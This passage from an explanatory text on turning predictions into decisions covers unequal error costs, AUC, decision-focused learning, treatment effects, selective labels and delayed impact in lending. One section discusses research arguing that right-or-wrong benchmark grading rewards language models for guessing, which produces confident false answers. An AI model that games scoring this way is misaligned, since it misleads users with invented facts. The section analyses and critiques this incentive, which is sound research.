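which reaches 50% when $q$ is 9.1%. *Resampling* changes the data instead. Elkan proves that to turn a 50% cut-off into a cut-off of $p^*$, one should multiply the number of non-default cases by $p^*/(1-p^*)$, which here is one tenth. From 10,000 past loans with 500 defaults, the lender would keep every default and a random 950 of the 9,500 repaid loans. It could also keep all the repaid loans and include each default ten times. With unlimited data, both versions lead to the same scores as the class weights. With limited data, throwing away 8,550 loans makes the estimates less reliable.

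Developers also resample because they expect learning methods to work better when the classes are about equal in size. If 5% of loans default, balancing the classes has the same effect as giving each default 19 times the weight of a repaid loan. The lender then refuses everyone whose risk of default is above 5%, as if a default cost 19 times what a repaid loan earns.

| Training data | Score at 4% risk | Score at 7% risk | Score at 30% risk | True risk at which the score reaches 50% |
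|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 4% | 7% | 30% | 50% |
| Defaults weighted ten times | 29% | 43% | 81% | 9.1% |
| Classes balanced | 44% | 59% | 89% | 5% |

The scores in the last two rows are no longer calibrated. A lender that knows the weight $k$ on defaults can recover the true risk from a score $s$ as $s/(s+k(1-s))$. But if a colleague who doesn't know about the weights uses the scores to set interest rates, an applicant with a 7% risk will pay the rate for a 43% or 59% risk.

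The same kind of correction works when the overall default rate changes. Elkan's formula converts a probability that is right for the old rate into one that is right for the new rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 10%, an applicant whose estimated risk was 8% now has a risk of 15.5% and crosses the lender's cut-off. The formula assumes that the characteristics of defaulters, and of good borrowers, have not changed. That would be wrong in a recession that put previously safe people out of work.

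Elkan doubted that rebalancing improves the model itself. Rebalancing changes only a Bayesian classifier's estimate of how common each class is, because the classifier learns what each class looks like separately. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, mostly end up with similar questions whatever the balance. The balance does affect *pruning*, which removes questions that seem to add little. When one class is rare, a standard pruning method often removes the whole tree, so every case is assigned to the common class. Elkan recommended training on the data as given, improving the probability estimates, and then using those estimates and the costs to make each decision.

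Maloof (2003) found a compatible result by experiment in *Learning when data sets are imbalanced and when costs are unequal*. In one application, resampling, moving the cut-off and changing the cost table produced classifiers on the same *ROC curve*, so all three offered the same trade-offs between the share of true cases a model catches and the share of other cases it wrongly flags. Margineantu, in *When Does Imbalanced Data Require Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also attributes the main difficulty with rare classes to the unequal costs of errors. Elkan's arguments concern the Bayesian and tree methods of 2001, and a single application can't establish whether the findings hold for newer ones, but the miscalibration in the table follows from the arithmetic of log loss and affects any method that minimises log loss well.

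Costs can also *vary by case*. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, approving a legitimate payment of $x$ dollars earns $0.02x$, and approving a fraudulent one loses $x$. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Setting the expected values equal gives

$$p^*=\frac{20+0.02x}{40+1.02x}$$

The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, a $100 payment above 15%, and a $1,000 payment above 4%. No single class weight or resampling ratio can produce all three cut-offs. The bank knows $x$ here, but a lender doesn't know in advance how much it will lose if a borrower defaults, so it has to estimate the costs as well as the probabilities, as Elkan notes in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare* (2001).

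With a *fixed budget*, the number of places sets the cut-off. A hospital with 100 places in a care programme might fill them in order of risk, so the cut-off is the risk of the hundredth patient. If each kind of error does the same harm to every patient, who gets a place depends only on the order of the list, not on the size of those harms or the model's calibration. But if the hundredth patient has a 30% risk, the hospital is still acting as though giving an unnecessary place did three sevenths as much harm as denying a needed one. If an unnecessary place does much less harm than that, the hospital needs more places, which a better ranking can't provide. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about the many models that organisations use to ration scarce help.

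In one evaluation, Epic's sepsis tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but produce more alerts, and staff who see too many alerts may start to ignore them. If they do, the harm from one false alert depends on how many others there are. A cost matrix can't represent this because it assigns one fixed value to each of the four possible outcomes.

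### Two models with the same AUC

Developers often compare models by AUC before anyone has decided how much each kind of error costs. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans and 100 of them would default. Model A predicts a 55% risk of default for 100 applicants and 5% for the other 900. Model B predicts a 19% risk for 500 applicants and 1% for the other 500. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and the lender chooses the best cut-off for its costs.

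| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Profit if a default loses €2,000 | €81,000 | €89,000 |
| Profit if a default loses €800 | €135,000 | €100,000 |

A and B have the same AUC, but which is better depends on how much a default costs. When defaults are expensive, B is better because it finds a large group of very safe borrowers. When they are cheaper, the lender can afford to approve most people, and A is better because it picks out the few worst risks.

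David Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explained what AUC averages over. Scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and let $c$ be the cost of refusing a good borrower. The best cut-off is then $c$ itself. Now take a calibrated model, let the lender use the best cut-off for each value of $c$, and average the resulting loss over values of $c$ that occur as often as the model assigns that risk. If a share $\pi$ of applicants default, the result is

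$$\text{average loss}=2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUC})$$

A higher AUC therefore does mean a lower average loss, but the model's own scores determine the costs used in the average. For A, 90% of the weight falls on a cut-off of 5%, which is right when a default costs 19 times what a good loan earns, and 10% falls on a cut-off of 55%. For B, half falls on 1% and half on 19%. Hand objected that the cost of an error depends on the lender's business, so it shouldn't change with the model being tested. He proposed the *H-measure*, which averages over the same spread of costs for every model. His original spread gave most weight to values of $c$ near one half. That doesn't suit a lender with a $c$ of 0.09 either, but the lender can use a different spread.

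Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011) by dropping Hand's assumption that users pick the best cut-off for their costs. If the cut-off is instead the score of a randomly chosen case, and $c$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, expected loss is again a linear function of AUC, but with the same distribution of costs for every model. One can also defend AUC as a measure of ranking alone, which needs no costs.

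The reply shows that AUC has a consistent meaning, but that meaning assumes a lender sets its cut-off by drawing an applicant at random, which no lender does. AUC is a reasonable summary when nobody knows how a model will be used. A lender that knows its costs even roughly can instead calculate profit over the plausible range of costs, as in the table.

### Training on the cost of the decision

The costs can also replace the training loss altogether, as in the decision-focused learning of the previous section. In Liu's notation, $c$ is now the cost of an action and $\hat c$ is the model's prediction of it. For a single loan, $c$ is −200 if the borrower repays and 2,000 if not. Let $w(\hat c)$ be 1 (approve) when the predicted cost is negative and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The *decision loss* is

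$$\ell(\hat c,c)=c\,w(\hat c)-c\,w(c)$$

or the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the best action in hindsight. It comes to €2,000 for an approved defaulter, €200 for a refused good borrower and zero otherwise. Decision-focused learning with two actions is therefore the cost-sensitive classification that we have already met. The same formula covers larger problems, such as choosing a delivery route, where $c$ and $w$ are lists of numbers.

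The usual approach, which researchers call *predict-then-optimise*, is to fit a model's predictions first and then choose the action that looks best given them. Its weakness is that the size of a prediction error is a poor guide to the harm it does. If a model predicts an 8% risk for an applicant whose true risk is 2%, the error of 6 percentage points costs nothing, because the lender approves the loan either way. If the true risk is instead 10%, the same prediction is off by only 2 points, but it leads the lender to approve a loan that loses €20 on average.

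Liu also argues that collecting extra information is most useful where it could change the decision. A lender that pays for detailed checks should therefore spend the money on applicants whose estimates are near the 9.1% cut-off. Once the whole margin of error around an estimate is on one side of the cut-off, further checks improve the prediction but not the decision.

To get round the zero gradient, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, replaced the decision loss with one called SPO+, which is among several such substitutes that Liu lists:

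$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c,c)=\max_{w}\,(c-2\hat c)\,w+2\hat c\,w(c)-c\,w(c)$$

For one loan, the SPO+ loss is $\max(0,\,200+2\hat c)$ if the borrower repays and $\max(0,\,2000-2\hat c)$ if they default. It is never smaller than the decision loss, and reducing it moves $\hat c$ towards values that give the right decision, so training can make progress.

A substitute loss can also change the decision. Take a large group of applicants with a 30% risk. Predicting a cost of −100, which is a profit of €100, gives an average SPO+ loss of $0.3\times2200=660$, while predicting 1,000 gives $0.7\times2200=1540$. The average is lowest at −100, so the lender approves the whole group and loses an average of €460 per loan. Because the two formulas are equally steep, the prediction that minimises SPO+ depends only on which outcome is more common, which brings back the 50% cut-off. Elmachtoub and Grigas's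 guarantee of correct decisions assumes, among other things, that costs are spread symmetrically around their mean, and the costs of a loan are very lopsided. A model trained with ordinary squared error on the same data would predict the mean cost of €460, and the lender would refuse the loans.

When the total cost is proportional to the unknown quantity, as it is here, a model that predicts the mean correctly leads to the best decision. A model that can represent the truth also learns faster when trained on ordinary prediction than when trained on the decision, because turning a prediction into a decision discards most of the information in each record and keeps little more than which side of the cut-off the record supports.

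For some problems, predicting the mean is not enough. An investor who dislikes variability needs to know how returns spread around their average, and the baker in the previous section needed a quantile of demand. Liu cites work on shops with several products in which no single set of predicted demands leads to the best order. Such a shop has to estimate the whole distribution of demand, which is harder than choosing between two training losses, as the lender did.

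### Why language models guess

Much like the lender, a language model that doesn't know an answer can either guess and risk an error or decline. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues (2025), three of the four from OpenAI, argue that the usual tests make declining a losing strategy. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it scores $p$ on average and declining scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score however small $p$ is.

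Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and stating this in the question. Answering then beats declining when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying by $1-t$ gives $p(1-t)>(1-p)t$, which simplifies to $p>t$. A penalty of 1 point makes it worthwhile to answer only above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. By the same rule, the lender in the loan example, which loses ten times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan, should approve only if it is at least 10/11, or 90.9%, confident of repayment.

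Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale of 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead graders to score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

OpenAI's web page about the paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but if each right answer earned a point and each error lost one, it would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer model −4. Both scores are worse than the zero a program would get by answering "I don't know" every time. The newer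 model scores higher than o4-mini at any penalty above about 0.04 points per error.

These figures also count somewhat against the argument. OpenAI released a model that declines half the questions and scores lower on accuracy, so the incentive to guess doesn't force developers to build models that always guess. The proof shows which behaviour maximises a test score. It can't establish how far the scores shape real models, because that depends on how much developers rely on them when choosing data, methods and versions to release.

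There is also evidence of a model declining when it is unsure. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o first answered questions and then had the option to decline. The researchers estimated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the possible answers. At 77% confidence, it was as likely to decline as to answer. That cut-off is right for a penalty of about 3.3 points per wrong answer and is far above the cut-off of zero that binary grading rewards, though different instructions might well change the model's cut-off.

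Confident errors may also have causes other than grading. Kalai and colleagues trace some to *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives at that stage, even if the data contain no mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that fine-tuning can concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers and that human feedback can reward a confident tone. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. The charts are compatible with any of the causes that act after pretraining.

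The proposed penalty also simplifies the problem, because it is the same for a wrong date in a quiz and a wrong dose of medicine unless someone sets a different $t$ for each. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but think this is impractical because the harm depends on the use and the user. They prefer an arbitrary penalty stated explicitly in the question, since a model can then adjust to it.

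*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were then at the frontier on 4,326 SimpleQA questions: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered both directly and with a safeguard, in which it wrote two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. When the questions didn't mention scoring, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every error penalty tested.

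That includes a penalty of zero, although for that case the researchers changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never declined. The models declined more often when the stated stakes were higher, but not nearly often enough. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which technique looks worth adopting. None of the models had trained under the new rules, so the experiment didn't test whether such training would make them guess less.

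Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward during training. They report that rewarding a model only for correct answers often harms its calibration and leads to more wrong answers in other subject areas. Their alternative asks the model for an answer and a confidence $q$, and subtracts a *Brier score*, the squared difference between $q$ and the result, where 1 means correct and 0 means wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

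$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, and its value there is $p^2$. The model therefore maximises its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence. Without the correctness term, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues found that training with the combined reward improved both accuracy and calibration. A user who knows how serious an error would be can then apply their own cut-off to the stated confidence.

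## Predicting an outcome and estimating the effect of an action

The lender in the previous section could decide from a single probability because it knew that a refused loan earned nothing. A college deciding which students get a tutor needs two probabilities for each student, because the value of tutoring depends on both the chance of passing with a tutor and the chance of passing without one.

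Statisticians describe this with *potential outcomes*. Each student has an outcome $Y(1)$ that would follow if the college provided a tutor, and an outcome $Y(0)$ that would follow if it didn't. Only one of the two ever happens. Given the facts $X$ that the college has about a student, a model could estimate any of three quantities:

- $E[Y\mid X]$, the expected recorded outcome, which mixes past students who had tutors with past students who didn't
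- $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, the expected outcome without a tutor
- $E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]$, the treatment effect

Take two invented students and one available tutor.

| | Chance of passing without a tutor | Chance with a tutor | Effect (points) | Similar students who had tutors in the past | Recorded pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 90% | 91% | +1 | 0% | 90% |
| Goran | 40% | 60% | +20 | 90% | 58% |

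Targeting by effect gives the tutor to Goran. Targeting by risk does too, because he is more likely to fail without help. If the college picked the student most likely to pass with a tutor, much as advertisers show ads to likely buyers, it would choose Farah and raise her chance of passing by one percentage point.

A model of recorded outcomes also gives Goran a lower chance of passing than Farah. But if the college offers tutors only to students whose predicted chance is under 50%, Goran won't get one, because his is 58%. His predicted chance is that high only because most students like him had tutors.

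Now suppose that tutoring would raise Farah's chance from 90% to 98%, but Goran's only from 40% to 43%, because he works in the evenings and would miss most sessions. The college would now choose Farah if it targeted by effect, but would still choose Goran if it targeted by risk, since neither student's chance without a tutor has changed. Even perfect predictions of $Y(0)$ would not show the college that Farah had become the better choice.

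The college might still prefer to help Goran. Liu and colleagues accept that giving priority to the people at greatest risk can match common ideas about who needs and deserves help. They ask institutions to make that choice openly, because it can reduce the total benefit. Here it would mean five fewer passes for every hundred tutors.

### Why asthma looked protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. One of the methods under test produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of death. (This is the case behind Wang and colleagues' asthma example, although the target was death rather than readmission.)

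The rule matched the records because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which protected them. But to decide who can safely stay at home, a hospital needs $E[Y(0)\mid X]$, where $Y(0)$ is a patient's outcome if the hospital doesn't admit them. Asthmatics are at much higher risk by that measure.

Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. But the researchers judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but worried more about similar patterns that nobody could find inside a neural network. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk.

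Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared protective, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete the asthma term from such a model or reverse its sign. But it is hard to tell from the records how large the corrected risk should be, because so few of these patients went without intensive treatment. The corrected model would probably also do slightly worse on test data, where asthmatics survive for the same reason as in the training data.

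Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it correct for actuarial purposes. An insurer forecasting deaths under the usual care wants to predict the recorded outcome, which reflects the benefit of that care.

Zhang and Coston describe a common repair for decision dependency, which is to train only on people who received the decision of interest. For Goran, that means the tenth of similar students who had no tutor, of whom 40% passed. (Language models that write prediction code often leave this step out unless the user prompts them, as a later section describes.)

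Models of recorded outcomes also go out of date when practice changes. If the college stopped tutoring, its forecast for Goran would be 18 points too high. Liu and colleagues mention the opposite error in criminal justice, where courts have introduced services that reduce rearrests. A risk model trained on older records overstates the current risk, producing what critics call "zombie predictions".

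### Loans that nobody made

Decision dependency changes the outcomes in the records, whereas selective labels leave some outcomes out. Suppose 100 applicants have almost no credit history. A loan officer interviews them and approves the 20 who impress her, but doesn't record her impressions in the loan file. One of the 20 defaults, and 24 of the 80 she refuses would have defaulted. The file then shows a default rate of 5% for people with almost no credit history, although the rate for all 100 applicants would have been 25%.

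If a model trained on that file replaces the officer and the lender keeps its 9.1% cut-off, the lender will approve the next 100 such applicants and can expect to lose €35,000. Testing the model on held-out loans would not reveal the error, because the officer chose those borrowers too.

The lender could collect the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random. If it made fifty loans to people like the 80 whom the officer refused, it would lose about €23,000 on average and could estimate their 30% default rate only to within about plus or minus 13 percentage points.

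Even complete repayment records would show only how the loan turned out for the lender. Whether the loan helps the borrower also depends on how they would have managed without it, which a loan file doesn't record.

### Accurate after deployment, and still harmful

Checking a model's accuracy after doctors start using it can fail to reveal that the model is harmful, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to spare some end-stage cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy. It builds a model of six-month survival and then treats only the patients with a good forecast, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited.

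To put invented numbers on this, let half the patients have each kind of tumour, and let radiotherapy help only those with fast-growing ones.

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Survival, all patients | AUC of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The centre treats everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| The centre treats only those with a good forecast | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

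One patient in ten dies because of the new policy. The model's AUC improves because the policy took treatment away from patients who already had the worse forecast, and their deaths match that forecast.

van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. They study a simple setting in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and the new model divides patients by one yes-or-no feature. If the treatment never hurts, then reserving it for patients with good forecasts always produces a self-fulfilling model. Whether the policy does harm depends on what came before. If doctors used to treat everyone, some patients lose a useful treatment. If they used to treat no one, the same rise in AUC accompanies a benefit.

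A useful model can also appear to fail. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks don't happen and AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only AUC might withdraw the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reading the independent study of Epic's sepsis tool with this possibility in mind, though a poor model would also produce a low AUC.

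A calibration check, by contrast, would show that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% now survive. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes. But if the centre responds by retraining, the new model will predict 20% survival for these patients, and the centre will keep refusing them radiotherapy.

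Real clinics rarely treat everyone or no one, so the proofs don't show how often this happens. In simulations of the same simple setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They recommend giving the model to randomly selected care-givers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients.

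### What it takes to estimate an effect

To estimate treatment effects from records, the college has to make some assumptions, which Liu and colleagues set out.

*Consistency* means that a tutored student's recorded result is the $Y(1)$ the college has in mind. It fails if "tutoring" sometimes meant weekly sessions and sometimes a single phone call. Researchers usually also assume no interference, meaning that one student's tutor doesn't affect another student's result, though a study group could break that assumption.

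*Ignorability* means that, among students with the same recorded facts, whether a student got a tutor is unrelated to how that student would have done with or without one. It fails if teachers assigned tutors to students who seemed motivated and nobody recorded motivation.

*Overlap* means that every kind of student had some chance of getting a tutor and some chance of going without. It fails for Farah in the first table. No student like her ever had a tutor, so the college's records can't show whether she would gain 1 point or 8.

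Write $T=1$ for students who had tutors and $T=0$ for the rest. Ignorability lets the tutored students stand in for everyone with the same $X$, so $E[Y(1)\mid X]=E[Y(1)\mid T=1,X]$. Consistency replaces $Y(1)$ on the right with the recorded $Y$. The same steps work for $Y(0)$, and overlap ensures that there are students in both groups to compare. The result is

$$E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid X]=E[Y\mid T=1,X]-E[Y\mid T=0,X]$$

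If the college assigns tutors by lottery, ignorability and overlap hold by design. This is the main benefit of randomisation, because the college can't verify ignorability from its records alone. Even with a lottery, what counts as tutoring can still vary from tutor to tutor, and students can still share notes.

It doesn't make the estimates precise either. Suppose the college runs a lottery in the second version of the example, with 100 tutored and 100 untutored students of each type. The two types differ by 50 points in their chance of passing without a tutor, with a standard error of about 6 points, so the college will easily see which type is at greater risk. Their treatment effects differ by only 5 points, with a standard error of about 8, so the estimated effect would be larger for the wrong type about one time in four. With 1,000 students in each group, that would fall to about one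 time in fifty.

### When is a forecast enough?

Some decisions don't require an effect estimate. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a policymaker considering a rain dance with one considering an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

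If $a$ is the action, $Y$ the outcome and $\pi(a,Y)$ the payoff, then

$$\frac{d\pi}{da}=\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial a}+\frac{\partial\pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial a}$$

The first term is the direct value of the action, which can depend on $Y$, since an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The second term is the value of the action's effect on $Y$. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first term is zero for the rain dance. Prediction is therefore enough when the action does not change the predicted outcome and the decision-maker already knows what the action is worth under each outcome.

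Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement. An operation costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies soon afterwards suffers without benefiting. They used records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to predict who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% died in that period. The death rate for the riskiest 1% is 56% in the paper's text but 43.5% in its table. In a simulation, they reassigned the operations of the riskiest 10% to eligible patients who had not had surgery, starting with those of median risk. This avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

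The argument assumes that high-risk patients who survive don't gain unusually much from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues found that these patients had about as many doctor's visits, physiotherapy sessions and injections for joint pain as others. This is evidence of how much their joints troubled them before surgery, but only indirect evidence of how much surgery would help them. There is also a selective labels problem, because the model learned from people whom surgeons had agreed to operate on. Some of the replacement patients may have gone without surgery because a doctor noticed something that the insurance claims didn't record.

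Kleinberg and colleagues also count bail as a prediction problem. Jailing a defendant largely prevents new offences in the community, so the main unknown is what the defendant would do if released. Liu and colleagues point out that courts use the same risk scores to assign people to supervised release. This means electronic monitoring in Cook County, and meant counselling and social services in a pilot in Queens. How supervision changes someone's behaviour is uncertain, and closer surveillance can itself lead to more recorded breaches of the conditions of release. A score good enough for choosing between jail and release may therefore be a poor guide to who should be supervised.

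Similarly, approving or refusing a standard loan is close to an umbrella problem for the lender, but setting the interest rate is not, because higher payments can cause the default the lender is trying to predict.

### How a biased estimate can choose better

Even when a decision depends on an effect, the best estimate of the effect may not lead to the best decision. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, point out that a decision-maker only needs to know whether the effect is above or below a cut-off.

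Suppose an ad pays for itself if it raises a customer's chance of buying by at least 1 percentage point, and its true effect on one customer is 3 percentage points. The advertiser can choose among four estimators of this effect, each with errors that follow a bell curve.

| Estimator | Average estimate (points) | Standard error | Chance of wrongly withholding the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, from a small experiment | 3 | 4 | 31% |
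| Slightly too low, from plentiful records | 2 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Much too low, from plentiful records | 0.5 | 0.5 | 84% |
| Much too high, from plentiful records | 6 | 0.5 | about 0% |

The second estimator is biased but nearly always leads to the right decision. The fourth has the largest bias and leads to the right decision even more often, although the same upward bias would waste ads on customers who aren't affected by them. For the third, collecting more records of the same kind would reduce the standard error and make the wrong decision almost certain.

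Advertisers often predict who will buy and show ads to those people, without estimating the ads' effect at all. Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that this can work when ads also tend to have large effects on people with high predicted outcomes, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the advertiser only needs a ranking. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) explains that an effect estimate built from two outcome predictions contains the sampling error of both, which can lead to more wrong decisions than the bias of using one prediction alone.

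They illustrate the point with data from the advertising platform Criteo on nearly 14 million users, 85% of whom had been randomly assigned to ads. One decision tree estimated the effect of the ad. Another predicted who would buy without it and was trained only on the no-ad group, so it had less than a sixth as much data. Choosing users by the second tree's predictions did at least as well at any given cost. The result comes from one dataset and one simple type of model, but it shows that the usual practice isn't necessarily naive.

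The method worked because likely buyers also responded most to the ads. Programmes that target by risk assume the opposite, that the people with the worst prospects will gain most. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, say that it isn't clear in advance whether to start with people whose predicted outcomes are low, high or in between. If a reminder doubled everyone's odds of applying for financial aid, people in the middle would gain most, because a 5% chance would rise to 9.5%, a 40% chance to 57%, and a 90% chance to 95%. The results of their own trial, which a later section covers, also favoured targeting students in the middle.

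Fernández-Loría and Provost acknowledge that outcome prediction has done badly in customer retention, where some customers react negatively to the offer. A model can also be trained to pick the best action, an approach that *A Comparison of Methods for Treatment Assignment with an Application to Playlist Generation* distinguishes from predicting outcomes and predicting effects. One version treats this as classification, with the action as the category and each past case weighted by how well it turned out. Fernández-Loría and Provost report that, for Spotify playlists, models trained to pick the best action still did better than models trained to estimate effects, even with more than half a billion observations.

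### Predictions as part of a policy

A ranking of likely buyers can't show whether the ad works on any of them. With a fixed budget, the advertiser may need only the ranking to decide whom to target, but it needs an effect estimate to decide whether the budget is worth spending. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) defends effect estimation partly because it lets decision-makers rule out treatments that don't work. Estimating effects also makes them state the assumptions under which their data can support a decision.

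More broadly, Liu and colleagues treat the introduction of a predictive model as a change of policy, because it alters who gets help or punishment, and they want institutions to compare it with the alternatives. For the college, these might include a simple eligibility rule, the teachers' own judgement, or spending the money on more tutors instead of a better ranking. Developers should work out how a prediction would lead to a decision, and the decision to an outcome, before they choose a target. A plain forecast may be enough, as Liu and colleagues accept, but developers can't know that until they have thought about what the action does.

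Fernández-Loría and Provost agree with much of this. They encourage firms to run randomised experiments on every kind of targeting policy, including those based on plain predictions, and note that evaluating a policy usually takes far less data than training a model of individual effects. The college could assign tutors by predicted risk in a random half of its departments and by its existing method in the rest, then compare pass rates. It would not need to estimate the effect on Farah or Goran to learn whether the new policy helped. The comparison would also include any teachers who ignored the model's recommendations, as the caseworkers in Liu and colleagues' example did.

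## Mathematical models of long-run effects

If the college in the previous section compares pass rates at the end of the year, it learns whether the new policy helped students pass, but not whether those students later graduate or whether they start to skip lectures because they expect a tutor. Most training objectives have the same limit. They score each prediction against one recorded outcome and treat people's behaviour as fixed, although a decision can change both that behaviour and the next dataset.

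Write $x_t$ for a borrower's situation in year $t$, $a_t$ for the lender's decision and $r(x_t,a_t)$ for its profit that year. Over time the lender earns

$$r(x_0,a_0)+r(x_1,a_1)+r(x_2,a_2)+\dots$$

where $x_1$ depends on $a_0$. A model trained on first-year profit covers only the first term. Suppose an expensive loan earns €30 this year but leaves the customer in arrears, which costs the lender €20 of other business in each of the next three years. The one-step objective favours the loan, although the lender ends up €30 worse off. More data on first-year profit wouldn't help. The lender needs some account of how $a_0$ changes $x_1$, and the following models differ mainly in what they assume about that.

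### When a loan lowers a credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single step of this process. Borrowers who repay gain credit-score points, borrowers who default lose points, and applicants whom the lender refuses keep the score they had. In the paper's simulations, repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150. If $\rho$ is the probability of repayment, the expected change from getting a loan is

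$$75\rho-150(1-\rho)=225\rho-150$$

which is positive only when $\rho$ is above two thirds.

The lender usually needs a higher repayment probability to break even than the borrower does. It breaks even at 80% if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, and at 90.9% if a default costs ten times as much, as for the lender in the section on unequal costs. In both cases, any loan that is profitable on average also raises the borrower's expected score. Liu, Dean and colleagues prove that a lender that only maximises profit can't lower a group's average score if its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. Expensive credit may not meet this condition. A lender that earns as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default will lend to anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and borrowers with a chance between 50% and two thirds will lose points on average.

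A fairness rule can also push lending into the harmful range. One common rule, *demographic parity*, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Suppose a lender earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default. Group B has 900 applicants, of whom 630 have a 95% chance of repaying and 270 have a 60% chance. Group A has 100 applicants, of whom 10 have a 90% chance, 20 have a 70% chance and 70 have a 50% chance.

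| What the lender does | Loans to group A | Average score change in group A | Profit on group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 10 | +5.25 | €500 |
| Maximises profit with equal approval rates | 70 | −8.25 | −€6,500 |
| Maximises group A's average score | 30 | +6.75 | −€500 |

Without the rule, the lender approves 70% of group B and 10% of group A. To equalise the rates, it can approve more of group A, which costs at most €150 per percentage point, or refuse good customers in group B, which costs €675 per percentage point. It therefore keeps all 630 good customers in group B and makes 70 loans to group A, 40 of them to people who are as likely to default as to repay. Equalising the rates this way costs the lender less when group A is smaller.

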